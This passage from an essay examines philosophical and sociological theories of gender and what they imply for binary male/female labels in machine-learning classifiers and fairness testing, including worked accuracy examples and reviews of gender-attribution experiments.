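According to Rea, Jenkins gives self-reports only ethical authority, as Bettcher did in 2009. Jenkins thinks they should be respected because failing to respect how trans people identify does them serious harm. Bettcher and Jenkins differ over what makes a person's gender what it is. Bettcher thinks the person's claim helps to do so, whereas Jenkins thinks the person's map does, and people need not be aware of their own maps. Jenkins's view makes mistakes easier to understand, since a trans woman can have the map for years before she thinks of herself as a woman. But her definition also allows a sincere report to be false,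 which is awkward for a theory meant to respect everyone's identification. Bettcher points out that some trans women may not have the map before they have lived as women. Jenkins says that her definition includes all trans women, but it is hard to see what guarantees this.

*Do Arguments for 'Trans Women are Women' Succeed?* objects that Jenkins asserted without argument that trans women are women. She acknowledged this, calling the claim a "foundational premise". Her definition therefore can't persuade someone who rejects the premise, though it may still correctly describe what a gender identity is.

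Other definitions have problems too. As Cosker-Rowland explains, Jennifer McKitrick defines gender identity as a disposition to act in ways that people associate with a gender, which seems to leave out anyone who ignores gender norms. Defining a woman as someone who identifies as a woman is circular. Elizabeth Barnes objects to identity accounts in general because some people with cognitive disabilities may have no gender identity, even though other people treat them as women or men. Kirk-Giannini proposes using gender identity for people who have one and social position for people who don't.

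### An institution that ranks people

None of this explains why American women earned 85% of what men earned in 2024. Dong and Wang (2026) use this figure in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* to illustrate why researchers need data on gender. Other sociologists start from such inequalities and treat gender as a system that produces them.

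In *Paradoxes of Gender* (1994), the sociologist Judith Lorber describes seeing a man on the subway put a baseball cap on a small child. She thought "boy", then noticed earrings, flowered shoes and lace on the socks, and changed her mind. This fits the theory that people do gender, but Lorber added that gender is also a system of stratification, which ranks groups and gives them unequal resources, and a social institution, a large and stable arrangement like schooling. If the man had left off the cap and the earrings, forms would still have asked for the child's gender. Open Oregon's *A Process, and a System, and a Social Institution*, a textbook chapter on her theory, points out that nearly every application form asks for gender, and that organisations sometimes use the answer to decide who is eligible for a job or a service.

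Joan Acker applied this kind of thinking to workplaces in *Hierarchies, Jobs, Bodies* (1990). She argued that a company's structure is itself gendered because it is built around a certain kind of worker, though people tend to see the structure as neutral and sexism as something that prejudiced employees bring into it. The person who best fits a seemingly neutral job description never gets pregnant, never has to collect a sick child, and has someone at home to do the cooking.

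Part of her evidence came from job evaluation, in which employers score jobs for skill and responsibility to set pay. When a manager delegates a task to a secretary, evaluators still credit the manager with responsibility for it, even if the secretary does all the work. The secretary's job therefore scores low even if no evaluator thinks badly of women. This helps explain why jobs usually held by women pay less, but it explains less well why a woman might earn less than a man in the same job.

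### Status beliefs

In *Unpacking the Gender System* (2004), Cecilia Ridgeway and Shelley Correll explain that through status beliefs, which are widely shared beliefs that one group deserves more respect and is more competent than another. The common beliefs about gender are that men are more competent at the things that count most, and that women are nicer and better at caring. People can act on a status belief without agreeing with it, as long as they expect others to hold it.

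In a meeting, for example, people sort one another by sex almost at once. They expect slightly more of the men, let them talk longer and take their suggestions more seriously. The men then seem more competent, which confirms the expectation. Each effect may be small, but the effects can add up over the thousands of meetings in a career.

Ridgeway and Correll also predict that men's advantage will be largest at tasks that people think of as masculine, smaller at neutral tasks, and slightly reversed at tasks such as childcare. This improves on West and Zimmerman's theory, which couldn't distinguish Margolis's puzzlement in the computer shop from the pressure on the engineer to stay out of her aeroplane. Status beliefs should affect the engineer much more, because people regarded aircraft design as men's work.

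Correll tested part of the theory in 2004 with an ability she had made up, "contrast sensitivity". All participants got the same scores on a test of it. When she told them that men usually did better, men rated their own ability higher than women did and showed more interest in careers that needed it. When she told them that the sexes did equally well, the gap disappeared. Since nobody had heard of the ability, earlier training in it can't explain the gap. The experiment shows that a belief about which sex is better at a task can change how people judge themselves within an hour, but not how much of the gap in real careers comes from this effect.

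### Pay at Risman's three levels

Barbara Risman's *Gender as a Social Structure* (2004) combines these theories by placing the causes of inequality at three levels: individuals, interactions and institutions. Suppose a couple, Ana and Tom, are accountants on equal salaries and have a baby.

At the institutional level, their employers give mothers longer leave than fathers and promote people who work late. These rules can cost Ana money even if nobody holds an opinion about her.

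At the level of interaction, Ana's manager expects mothers to be less committed to their work. In an experiment that Correll, Stephen Benard and In Paik published in 2007, people assessing job applicants recommended starting salaries about $11,000 lower for mothers than for equally qualified women without children. They did not penalise fathers.

At the individual level, Ana may not apply for a senior post because she has come to feel that ambition doesn't suit a mother. Jenkins uses a similar example to separate two kinds of harm. Discrimination by an employer affects people the employer takes to be women, however they identify, whereas internalised stereotypes affect people who identify as women, even if others don't see them that way.

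The levels also reinforce one another. Once Ana earns less than Tom, it makes financial sense for her, not him, to work fewer hours, and her manager feels justified in having expected it. Giving fathers the same leave would change a rule but not necessarily the manager's expectations or Ana's ambitions, so Risman argues that reformers must consider all three levels.

The model is more useful for listing causes than for measuring them. The 85% figure can't be divided into individual, interactional and institutional parts, because each affects the others. Some comparisons still help. In the 1980s, Risman studied men who were raising children alone because their wives had died or left, and found that they cared for the children much as mothers did. Their upbringing as boys had not prevented this, which suggests that circumstances explain much of what people attribute to personality.

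### Haslanger's definition

Most of these sociologists ask how the hierarchy works and take for granted who counts as a woman. Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) made the hierarchy part of the definition of a woman. Teaching notes from her university (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2019) list two problems she was trying to solve. The first is that women's social roles vary so much that it is hard to find one all women share. The second is that any definition risks making some women look more genuine than others.

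Haslanger therefore asked which concept would be most useful to people trying to end injustice, a method she calls ameliorative inquiry. In her definition, which Jenkins quotes in full, someone functions as a woman in a setting if three things are true:

1. Others observe or imagine that she has bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction.
2. In that setting's ideology, those features mark her as someone who ought to occupy a certain kind of position, and the position is in fact subordinate.
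3. This marking plays a role in her actual subordination.

Haslanger defines women as people whom others subordinate, "regularly and for the most part", because they presume them to be female, and men as people whom others privilege because they presume them to be male. The subordination can take any form, so both a servant and a surgeon can count as women. Under this definition, a female person whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, and a just society would have no women in it. Haslanger accepted both implications and considered the second a goal.

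Jenkins objects that Haslanger's definition excludes many trans women, and she considers four situations. In the first, a trans woman hasn't told anyone and people take her for a man. In the second, she presents as a woman but others see a man pretending. In the third, others accept her as a woman because they believe she has female bodily features. In the fourth, a supportive community accepts her whatever body they think she has. She functions as a woman under the definition only in the third situation, and only if people also subordinate her. Changing the first condition from presumed body to presumed identity wouldn't solve this, because nobody presumes anything about the identity of a woman who hasn't told them, so no definition based on how others treat people can include her.

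Jenkins considers a reply on Haslanger's behalf, that one can describe an unjust system without endorsing it. If the system doesn't class some trans women as women, that is one more thing wrong with it. Haslanger also allows that "gender" has other senses, including identity. Jenkins answers that Haslanger treats social class as the central sense, so many trans women would be women only in a secondary sense.

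Jenkins proposes keeping both concepts and giving them equal importance. She had needed both when she helped to organise a women-only march against violence. The committee invited all "self-defining women", and also people who did not define themselves as women but faced discrimination because others perceived them as female. Jenkins recommends using the word "woman" in the identity sense.

Her objection is strong against Haslanger's definition as an account of who is a woman. It is much weaker against the definition as an explanation of whom an employer underpays, because the employer acts on what he presumes about a person. Jenkins keeps a shortened version of the definition for that purpose.

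### Race and class

Haslanger's definition leaves the form of subordination open because it differs so much between women. In 1976, for example, a US court ruled on a claim by five black women against General Motors, a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made famous in 1989. The company had hired no black women before 1964, so black women suffered badly when it laid off its newest workers first. The court saw no sex discrimination because the company had employed women for years, although those women were white. It also refused to let the plaintiffs combine race and sex in one claim.

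Crenshaw used the term intersectionality for the general point that a black woman's position is not the sum of a white woman's and a black man's. The Combahee River Collective, a group of black feminists, had made the argument in 1977. They gave the example of white men raping black women as a means of political repression, which they described as "neither solely racial nor solely sexual".

Class also affects whether others see someone as a woman. Jenkins notes that hormones, surgery and certain clothes cost money. When some trans women proposed that a women's music festival in Michigan admit only trans women who had had surgery, Emi Koyama objected that the rule would favour those who could afford it.

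### Oyěwùmí on Yoruba society

Intersectionality rests on the assumptions that gender exists in every society and that race and class alter it. The Nigerian sociologist Oyèrónkẹ́ Oyěwùmí rejected the first assumption in *The Invention of Women* (1997). She argued that "woman" was not a social category among the Ọ̀yọ́-Yorùbá, in what is now south-western Nigeria, before European colonisation. In her account, people recognised reproductive differences between bodies but ranked one another mainly by seniority.

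Much of Oyěwùmí's evidence comes from language. Yoruba pronouns indicate seniority, not gender, and the words for siblings distinguish older from younger rather than brother from sister. Translators use "husband" for *ọkọ* and "wife" for *ìyàwó*, but she argues that the words separate people born into a family from those who marry into it. A woman is therefore *ọkọ* to her brother's wife. Colonial officials later dealt with male chiefs and shut women out of the new state, which Oyěwùmí argues created "women" as a subordinate group.

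In the best-known criticism, Bibi Bakare-Yusuf objects that Oyěwùmí infers too much from words, since a society can treat men and women unequally even if its language has no gendered pronouns. English speakers say "doctor" for both sexes, and that has never guaranteed equal treatment. Bakare-Yusuf also doubts that seniority could work separately from other kinds of power. For example, brides moved into their husbands' families, where they ranked below people born there, so a rule about seniority put female people in the junior position.

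Oyěwùmí's strongest claim, that gender was absent, is therefore hard to defend. The criticism doesn't refute the weaker claim that seniority could outrank sex in many dealings and that colonial rule made sex matter more. Researchers therefore have to study each society to find out how much gender organises it. María Lugones went further and argued that colonisers counted colonised and enslaved people as male and female but not as men and women. Brooklyn Leo objects that her account still sorts everyone into two anatomical sexes, and so overlooks what colonisers did to Two-Spirit people, Indigenous North Americans whose genders don't fit that division.

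### The three accounts compared

The case of Sam, the nonbinary person whom a ticket clerk called "sir", shows how much the accounts can differ. Suppose that Sam's colleagues, like most people who know Sam, take Sam for a woman, and that a manager refuses Sam a promotion because women of Sam's age might become pregnant.

| | Doing | Identity | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gender is | Conduct that people manage in light of their sex category | A category that a person claims (Bettcher) or a map of the norms that apply to oneself (Jenkins) | A position in a system that ranks people by presumed sex |
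| Who or what settles it | The people present, who assign a sex category and judge conduct by it | The person, through a successful claim or through the map | Institutions and shared beliefs, through how they lead others to treat the person |
| Whether it can vary by setting | Yes, from one encounter to the next | Mostly not, though it can change over a life and the words can differ in meaning between communities | Yes, but Haslanger's definition goes by how others usually treat the person |
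| Sam's gender | Treated as a man at the ticket window and as a woman at work | Nonbinary | Woman |

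## What the theories imply for a male/female label

A male/female column has one cell for Sam and cannot record "nonbinary". Whoever fills in the cell has to choose one of the three accounts of gender, usually without noticing. If gender is conduct that other people judge, the cell can record how one observer classified Sam on one occasion. If gender is an identity, Sam has to supply the value, and the column needs more than two options. If gender is a position in a hierarchy, the cell should record what people with power over Sam usually presume Sam to be.

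A developer might call this a problem of accuracy, which better data will solve. Zajko argues that it won't:

1. People and institutions sort bodies into two sexes. Bodies do not all fit neatly, so doctors have to decide what to do with the ones that don't.
2. "Bias" has two meanings in discussions of AI. A biased system may be inaccurate, or it may accurately reproduce something undesirable, such as an existing inequality.
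3. A classifier could therefore put everyone in the correct box, male or female, and still help to reproduce gender as a social structure.

### Two meanings of bias

The distinction between the meanings of "bias" is the easiest part to accept. Suppose 90 of every 100 pilots are men. An image search that returns nine men for every woman matches the ratio in the profession, and adding more photographs of pilots won't change the result. Someone who dislikes the result must object to the imbalance in the profession, or to the search engine showing it to schoolchildren who are choosing a career.

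AI researchers argued about this publicly in 2020, after a program for sharpening blurry photographs turned a picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Zajko thinks that such remarks, though often true, let developers treat the inequality behind the data as somebody else's problem.

However, "undesirable" is a broad term, and Zajko admits that calling a pattern undesirable does not specify what should replace it. A historian of aviation may want the photographs that a careers adviser wants to avoid, so critics of an accurate system have to explain which pattern they object to and in which use.

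### One classifier with three scores

Accuracy is also less straightforward than the distinction suggests. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 980 are cisgender, 12 are trans men or trans women, and 8 are nonbinary. Observers label everyone "male" or "female". They label all the cisgender people correctly, which is better than real observers do. They label 8 of the 12 trans people as their own gender, and the other 4 and all 8 nonbinary people as their birth sex. A classifier then learns to copy the observers' labels perfectly.

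The table counts the labels that are correct under each choice of ground truth.

| Group | People | Perceived gender | Gender identity | Sex recorded at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender | 980 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Trans men and women | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Nonbinary | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 988 | 992 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 98.8% | 99.2% |

The classifier and its outputs are the same in every column. More data would only make each score more precise. The margin of error around 98.8% is about 0.7 percentage points with a random sample of 1,000 people, and about 0.02 with a million people from the same population. The right column to use as ground truth depends on what the label is for, so more data cannot settle it. A company checking whether managers underpay people they take for women needs perceived gender. An app that addresses its users as "Mr" or "Ms" needs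 their gender identity.

Better training can't make the scores agree either. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier so that it labels all 12 trans people by their own gender, and its other labels stay the same. Its score against identity rises to 99.2%, the highest it can reach without a label for nonbinary people, but its score against birth sex falls to 98.8%.

The averages also don't show who gets the wrong label. Measured against identity, the original classifier makes 12 errors, all among the 20 trans and nonbinary people, so it misgenders 60% of them and no cisgender people. Those same 12 labels are correct if the classifier is meant to record how people are perceived. Zajko's two meanings of bias are therefore harder to separate than they look, because developers can't call a label inaccurate until they have decided what it should record, and that decision is partly about what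 is desirable.

### Whether sex is a binary fact

Some philosophers would say the choice of column is easy. In their view, sex is a fact about bodies, so the score that matters is 99.2%, and doctors who classify a baby are recording an existing difference.

Alex Byrne defines sex by gametes, or reproductive cells. Valero (2023) quotes his 2018 argument that females produce large gametes and males small ones, and that there are only two sexes because no species has a third gamete of intermediate size. Kathleen Stock devotes a chapter of *Material Girls* (2021) to defending the claim that "binary sex exists".

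Boys don't produce sperm, and neither do men who have lost their testes, so a definition based on producing gametes needs refining. In *Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes* (Reality's Last Stand), the biologist Colin Wright classifies people by whether their reproductive system has the function of producing sperm or ova. A system can have a function it isn't performing, just as a stopped heart is still an organ for pumping blood. *Is Sex Binary?* (Skeptic) proposes a more practical definition, under which a female is anyone who has, once had or is developing the traits needed to reproduce as an egg producer.

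Defenders of these definitions can treat most intersex conditions as variations within the two sexes, since defining sex by gametes never implied that all male bodies look alike. Mulder (2025) argues in *Has Sex Been Redefined?* that the scientific findings about such variation are unsurprising and give people with a binary definition no reason to change their minds.

Sex is also usually apparent, because adult men and women tend to differ in beards, voices and face shape, as well as in clothes. On this view, a face classifier measures something real with some error, like an imprecise thermometer. The 8 trans people whom the observers read as their own gender count as 8 of its errors.

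This objection defeats a strong reading of Zajko's first step. Doctors may have to work to classify bodies, but laboratories also have to work to identify blood types, and they don't create blood types by doing so. Zajko has better evidence in the operations on intersex people, in which surgeons changed ambiguous bodies to match the categories. But these operations affected few people and can't show that the difference between everybody else's bodies is social.

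Mahr (2026), in *Response to Wright's (2025) "Why There Are Exactly Two Sexes"*, objects that defining sex by gametes is "a choice shaped by historical and cultural norms". Wright's reply, *Nothing in the Biology of the Sexes Makes Sense*, accepts that the words are conventions but says that the two kinds of gamete are not. Wright is right about the gametes, but their existence doesn't determine which fact about a person a form should ask for. Scientific American's *To Understand Sex, We Need to Ask the Right Questions* points out that even the number of sexes depends on the question, since most living things don't reproduce sexually. Similarly, a clinic inviting people to cervical screening needs to know who has a cervix, and some people who are female by Byrne's definition have had theirs removed.

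A better reply accepts Byrne's definition and asks how a gender label relates to it. Photographs don't show gametes, and the people who fill in birth records don't observe them either. IFLScience's *There really is no clean definition of biological sex* quotes the researchers Eppley and Lee, who say that scientists using such a criterion have to make assumptions when they don't measure the trait directly. Labeling a photograph assumes that the face and hair indicate the sex on the birth record, that the record indicates anatomy, and that the anatomy indicates reproductive function. These assumptions hold for most people, which is why the score is as high as 99.2%. Where they fail, the classifier could be wrong about a person's sex even if Byrne is right about it, and developers could still have good reasons to use the person's gender identity in an app.

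### What a model can read from a social process

Another objection is that gender can be a social process and still be readable by software, because even a process with no biological basis can produce regular patterns. Accents, for example, are social in that people learn them, can change them and use them to judge one another, yet software can recognise them.

West and Zimmerman's theory predicts that gender classifiers will usually work, which is consistent with the near-perfect scores that some reach. If people expect others to judge them by their sex category, most will make that category easy to see, and a camera can record the same hair, clothes and make-up that human observers use.

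For some purposes, the traces are what matter. Dong and Wang mention women and nonbinary researchers who walk into a room of perceived men at a computer science conference and feel like the only gender minority there, without knowing how anyone in the room identifies. Employers who discriminate often don't know how people identify either. Inferred labels might therefore validly measure some kinds of discrimination, whether or not anyone has a legitimate claim to assign them.

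The objection refutes the claim that a social process can't be predicted. It doesn't show that a successful prediction has found two natural kinds of person, although neuroscientists have repeatedly drawn that conclusion from brain scans. In *Because the machine can discriminate*, Lockhart collected 53 papers published up to early 2021 that used models to predict sex from brain images. The papers' best accuracies ranged from 51% to 98% and averaged 82%. Twenty-six of the papers aimed mainly to show that human brains come in distinct male and female forms.

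In 2015, the neuroscientist Daphna Joel and her colleagues reported that individual brains are mosaics, mixing features more common in women with features more common in men. Within four months, the same journal published three replies that used machine learning to classify brains as male or female. One reached an accuracy of about 80% and concluded that brains are "typically male or typically female". Another reported 95%, which fell to 70% after its authors controlled for confounding variables.

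These results show that brain scans contain some information about sex. Height does too, but people don't usually conclude from this that there are male heights and female heights. Most of the papers used a support vector machine, which with real data generally needs a setting that lets some points fall on the wrong side of its boundary. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of model without the threshold that turns scores into labels, and concluded that brains lie on a continuum. Since the method can be used to illustrate either two categories or a continuum, its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

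Another 16 papers used sex only to demonstrate a new technique. One explained the choice by calling gender "the golden standard in the neuroimaging field". The researchers behind these papers assumed that brains divide into male and female and took high accuracy as proof of a good method. Others took high accuracy as proof that brains divide that way, so each group assumed what the other was trying to prove.

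Lockhart (2022), in *Gender, Sex, and the Constraints of Machine Learning Methods*, suggests that researchers keep choosing this variable because it looks simple, unambiguous and binary, which is what machine learning handles best. But Lockhart adds that gender mostly gets into models without researchers intending it, because models search data for associations and gendered associations are everywhere. A model can therefore still pick up gender from job titles and shopping habits after the gender column is deleted.

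Including the column can also mislead readers. *Sex in the medical machine* examines three uses of sex in predictive models for Alzheimer's disease and warns that readers are likely to interpret sex as a biological cause, even when the model's builders intended no causal claim. A model can predict correctly from a difference between men and women without showing whether that difference comes from hormones or schooling.

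### Changing only the gender

Many tests of fairness go further and ask what would have happened to the same person with a different gender. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives a standard definition of counterfactual fairness, under which an algorithm must give the same output for a person as for that person as they would have been with a different value of the protected variable. *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) codes female as 0 and male as 1, and calculates a related gap:

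P(Y ≥ τ | do(A = 0)) − P(Y ≥ τ | do(A = 1))

Here A is gender, Y is the score that decides the outcome, and τ is the threshold a person must reach. The expression do(A = 0) means setting everyone's gender to female and using the causal model to work out the consequences. A negative result means being female lowers the chance of reaching the threshold.

The simplest such test changes only the male/female entry in the table. For Ana, the accountant with a baby, this produces a man called Ana who took maternity leave. *A Proof System* notes that gender affects other features, such as job opportunities, so a realistic counterpart would differ in those too, and the tester has to decide which of Ana's other entries to change.

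*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* argues that causal models can't settle this, because they treat sex as something separate from its supposed effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. A causal modeller can write this as two equations:

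department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

To isolate the direct effect of sex, the modeller imagines that everyone applies to the mathematics department, then switches the sex on the forms and compares the admission rates. This assumes modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change without changing the others. Here, the assumption is that the modeller can cut the link between sex and choice of department without changing what "sex" means in the second equation.

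More men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate the subject with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard such facts as part of what it is to be a man or a woman in this society, rather than as effects of it. On this view, if those facts changed, admissions staff would no longer be reacting to the same category. How staff would treat women if equal numbers of men and women applied may therefore reveal little about whether they discriminate now.

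Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, since attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would be discrimination like sex discrimination. They conclude that a category that can be discriminated against must consist of more than a shared physical trait.

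That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The social facts that explain why it is wrong to reject people for a trait need not be part of the trait. People in the imagined society would still have attached earlobes in the ordinary sense, and Byrne could say the same about sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is convincing about sex as a social status, which is what they mean by the word, but it doesn't refute a biologist who uses the word differently.

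One reply from causal modellers is that researchers can reason about changing someone's gender even though nobody can do it in practice. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) attributes this argument to Judea Pearl and Matt Kusner. It answers statisticians who accept "no causation without manipulation", but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who object that it is unclear what the change would consist of.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the perception of a trait instead. An experimenter can put "Greg" or "Emily" on the same CV and compare the replies. This suits perceived gender, since the employer knows only what is on the page. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, object that this only moves the problem from the trait to its perception, because what an employer perceives in one line of a CV affects how they read the others.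 For example, a year's gap might suggest childcare on Emily's CV and travel on Greg's.

Mossé and colleagues' own solution uses two causal models at different levels of detail. They illustrate it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. In the more detailed model, the bird pecks because an object is crimson, and in the simpler one, because it is red. Putting "red" and "crimson" in the same model as separate causes would be a mistake, since nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. But the simpler model is still correct, because every shade of red makes the bird peck and no shade of blue does.

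They apply this mainly to race but say it also works for gender. Gender would be the colour, and names, clothes, bodies and social position would be among the shades. Changing a person's gender in the simple model means changing enough of those details in the other model. The details can be part of gender, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say, and gender can still cause an employer to reject someone.

The method requires different ways of making the same change to have roughly the same effect, a condition Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency. If changing the name on a CV loses an applicant many interviews but changing the sports club loses them none, there is no single "effect of gender" for a test to find. They leave open whether social categories such as race meet the condition across many settings, which they say is largely a matter for evidence.

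The tester still has to choose what to keep the same when changing gender. Mossé and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man and a woman go to interviews with similar CVs and answers, both wearing make-up and skirts. Only their gender differs, but the man breaks a norm by wearing a skirt and the woman doesn't. In 2020 the US Supreme Court faced a similar choice in the case of a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. The majority and the dissenters both thought they were changing only his sex, but they chose different comparisons. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

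Mossé and colleagues accept that facts alone don't settle where to draw the boundary in such cases, and they offer their framework as a way to state that choice openly. The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that "change only the gender" is an incomplete instruction, but a tester can make it usable by specifying which details change along with gender.

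The choice of causal model can reverse a result. *Implementing Causal Perception* compares two receivers, parties who interpret the same decisions through different causal models. Only one model has a direct arrow from gender to the decision. In the counterfactual version of the test, with a threshold of 0.70, the gap was −0.150 under that model, which suggests a disadvantage for women, and +0.037 under the other, which suggests a slight advantage. Anyone who publishes the gap should therefore publish the causal model with it.

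Other researchers try to avoid the problem:

- *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses backtracking counterfactuals, which ask how earlier circumstances would have had to differ, and so doesn't need to assume modularity.
- *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) leaves social categories out of the diagram as causes and uses at most one of their defining features, chosen so that someone could intervene on it.
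- *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) asks researchers to model people's surroundings as well, because no feature of an individual captures them.

The last proposal best fits the theory of gender as a hierarchy. Changing the male/female label in Ana's row won't reveal a rule that gives mothers longer leave than fathers, because the rule isn't a fact about Ana.

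### How labels change the people they describe

People can change in response to a gender label, whereas recording their height doesn't change it. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. One of his main examples was multiple personality. After psychiatrists began to publicise the diagnosis in the 1970s, more patients showed the condition and reported more personalities each, and psychiatrists then revised their account of it. Drawing on Haslanger, Mossé and colleagues similarly call a kind causally constructed if its members' typical features depend on how people classify them.

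A gender classifier could start a feedback loop too. Suppose a women-only app checks selfies and rejects some trans women and some cisgender women with short hair. A few of them put on make-up and try again, and the rest give up, so the women who get in look more like the women the classifier already accepted. If the company retrains the classifier on their photographs, the classifier's measured accuracy will probably rise, because the women it used to misclassify have changed their appearance or left. The app would have two of the five types of feedback loop that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes, because its decisions would affect both who appears in later data and people's recorded features.

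This explains how a classifier could have the effect Zajko describes, but the explanation depends on the app turning people away. Labelling people male or female doesn't by itself rank men above women or assume that anyone is heterosexual, and a pay audit can use the same labels to expose an inequality. An accurate binary classifier can therefore reproduce the gender system, as Zajko says, but whether it does depends on what people do with its output. If a shop's camera labels people without their knowledge, they can't react to the label, but the shop can still treat them differently because of it.

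Institutions can also force people to live with a category. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that classifications become part of the background, so most people notice one only when it doesn't fit them. They use the word "torque" for the strain on someone whose life doesn't match the official category. One of their examples is Sandra Laing, a South African girl with two white parents. In 1966 the apartheid state reclassified her as coloured, and her white school expelled her. A face classifier's labels have that kind of power only if an institution acts on them.

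Datasets can keep categories in use after people have rejected them. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, write that declaring a taxonomy "brings some things into existence while rendering others invisible". ImageNet, the image collection used in the 2012 contest, took its categories from WordNet, an older database of English words. Its creators later decided to keep only 158 of its 2,832 categories for people. Prabhu and Birhane found that a company's dataset contained at least 315 of the categories ImageNet's creators had judged impossible to identify from a picture. That dataset's labels for people included "transvestite" and "mamma's boy".

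A model's fixed boundary is also harder to challenge than a person's judgement. When the ticket clerk says "sir", Sam can object, and the clerk can look again and apologise. If a ticket machine with a camera makes the same mistake, Sam's objection has no effect unless the designers provided a way to enter it. Someone Sam will never meet set the threshold months earlier, and every station with the same software will probably repeat the error. Lockhart quotes the sociologist Trevor Pinch, who wrote that technologies are powerful because the social choices in them "appear to have vanished".

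People can be stubborn too, and a prejudiced clerk may leave no record. An auditor can test a classifier on thousands of photographs and count its errors, which nobody can do with a clerk, and a single correction can be applied at every station. Lockhart also describes Greta Krippner and Daniel Hirschman's research on insurance and credit. Insurers who openly charged women and men different prices gave the women's movement a clear target. Credit scores combine so many details that two people with the same score may have nothing else in common, which makes it harder for them to organise. Although it doesn't help Sam at the ticket machine, a male/female label that a company publishes is, by that reasoning, easier to fight than a gender inference hidden inside a score.

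## Experiments, fieldwork and surveys on how people assign gender

Most face datasets take their gender labels from human judgements, so a classifier trained on them learns whatever rules people use to tell men from women. Researchers have looked for those rules by showing people drawings and photographs, and by reading press reports of disputes over who counts as a woman. They have also compared the gender telephone interviewers inferred from respondents' voices with the gender respondents reported.

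### Drawings with conflicting cues

In their 1978 book, Kessler and McKenna describe an experiment they ran to test their ideas about gender attribution. They drew single features on 11 transparent plastic sheets: long or short hair, wide or narrow hips, breasts or a flat chest, body hair, a penis, a vulva, and a unisex shirt and trousers. They laid the sheets over a figure with a face meant to be neutral, making 96 combinations, such as a person with breasts, body hair and a penis. Each of 960 adults judged one figure, an average of ten per figure. Participants said whether the figure was male or female, rated how sure they were from 1 to 7, and explained how they would change it to make it the other gender.

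Some features counted more than others, so a figure with mostly female features often did not look female to most people. Adding a penis raised the share of "male" answers from 69% to 96%, while a vulva did much less to make people answer "female". People's suggestions for changing the figures also focused more on the penis than the vagina. To turn a male figure into a female one, 38% of people mentioned removing the penis, but only 1% said that it needed a vagina. To turn a female figure into a male one, 32% suggested adding a penis and 1% suggested removing the vagina.

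Kessler and McKenna summed up the rule as "See someone as female only when you cannot see them as male". It resembles the if-can test that West and Zimmerman later borrowed from Sacks, except that people try "male" first. Kessler and McKenna suggested that people lean towards "male" because men have more power. The experiment can't test that explanation, since it didn't compare societies where men have more power with societies where they have less.

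Wenzlaff, Briken and Dekker (2018), in *If there’s a penis, it’s most likely a man*, repeated part of the experiment in Germany. Forty people judged digital copies of the drawings while a camera tracked their eyes. The analysis covers four drawings.

| Drawing | Answers that matched the genitals |
|---|---|
| Penis, all other cues male | 100% |
| Vulva, all other cues female | 92.5% |
| Penis, all other cues female | 75% |
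| Vulva, all other cues male | 55% |

Thirty of the 40 people said that a figure with long hair, breasts, wide hips and a penis was male. The ten who called it female looked at its head, chest and genitals for about twice as long as the others, whereas people who disregarded the vulva took no extra time. These numbers are small, so the direction of the difference between penis and vulva is more trustworthy than its size.

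Wenzlaff and colleagues expected the penis to matter less than in the 1970s, because attitudes to gender have changed, and they contrast their 75% with the earlier near-complete agreement. But the earlier 96% appears to be an average over many figures, some of which had plenty of other male features, while the 75% comes from the one drawing in which everything else was female. We therefore can't tell from these two numbers whether anything changed.

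Some participants explained that they had taken the figure with a penis for a transgender woman who had not yet had surgery, and so chose "female". Others could imagine a man losing his penis, for instance in an accident, but not a woman having one. The drawings also had faults. Some people thought the "neutral" face looked male, saw its upper lip as a moustache, or took the breasts for a muscular chest.

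The researchers control every cue in this design, so they know which one changed the answer, but people rarely have to classify naked strangers in everyday life. The Society Pages describes a rival reading by the sociologist Michael Kimmel, who thinks one of Kessler and McKenna's figures looks male despite its vulva and another looks female despite its penis. He concludes that hair and body shape matter more than genitals in social life. On the most similar drawings in the German experiment, only 45% and 25% of people saw the figures as he did. His point about social life still holds, because the people we meet are usually dressed.

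Kessler and McKenna proposed that observers assume the presence of genitals they can't see, which they called "cultural genitals". Testing this would require finding out what people assume about a clothed figure and when they start to assume it.

People also lean towards "male" when there is no body to judge. Wardle and her colleagues showed more than 3,800 US adults about 250 photographs of objects that seem to have faces, such as potatoes and suitcases. According to Science News Explores' *Americans tend to see imaginary faces as male, not female*, the participants chose "male" about four times as often as "female". They could also answer "neither", so the lean can't come only from a forced choice between two words.

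### Faces with the hair hidden

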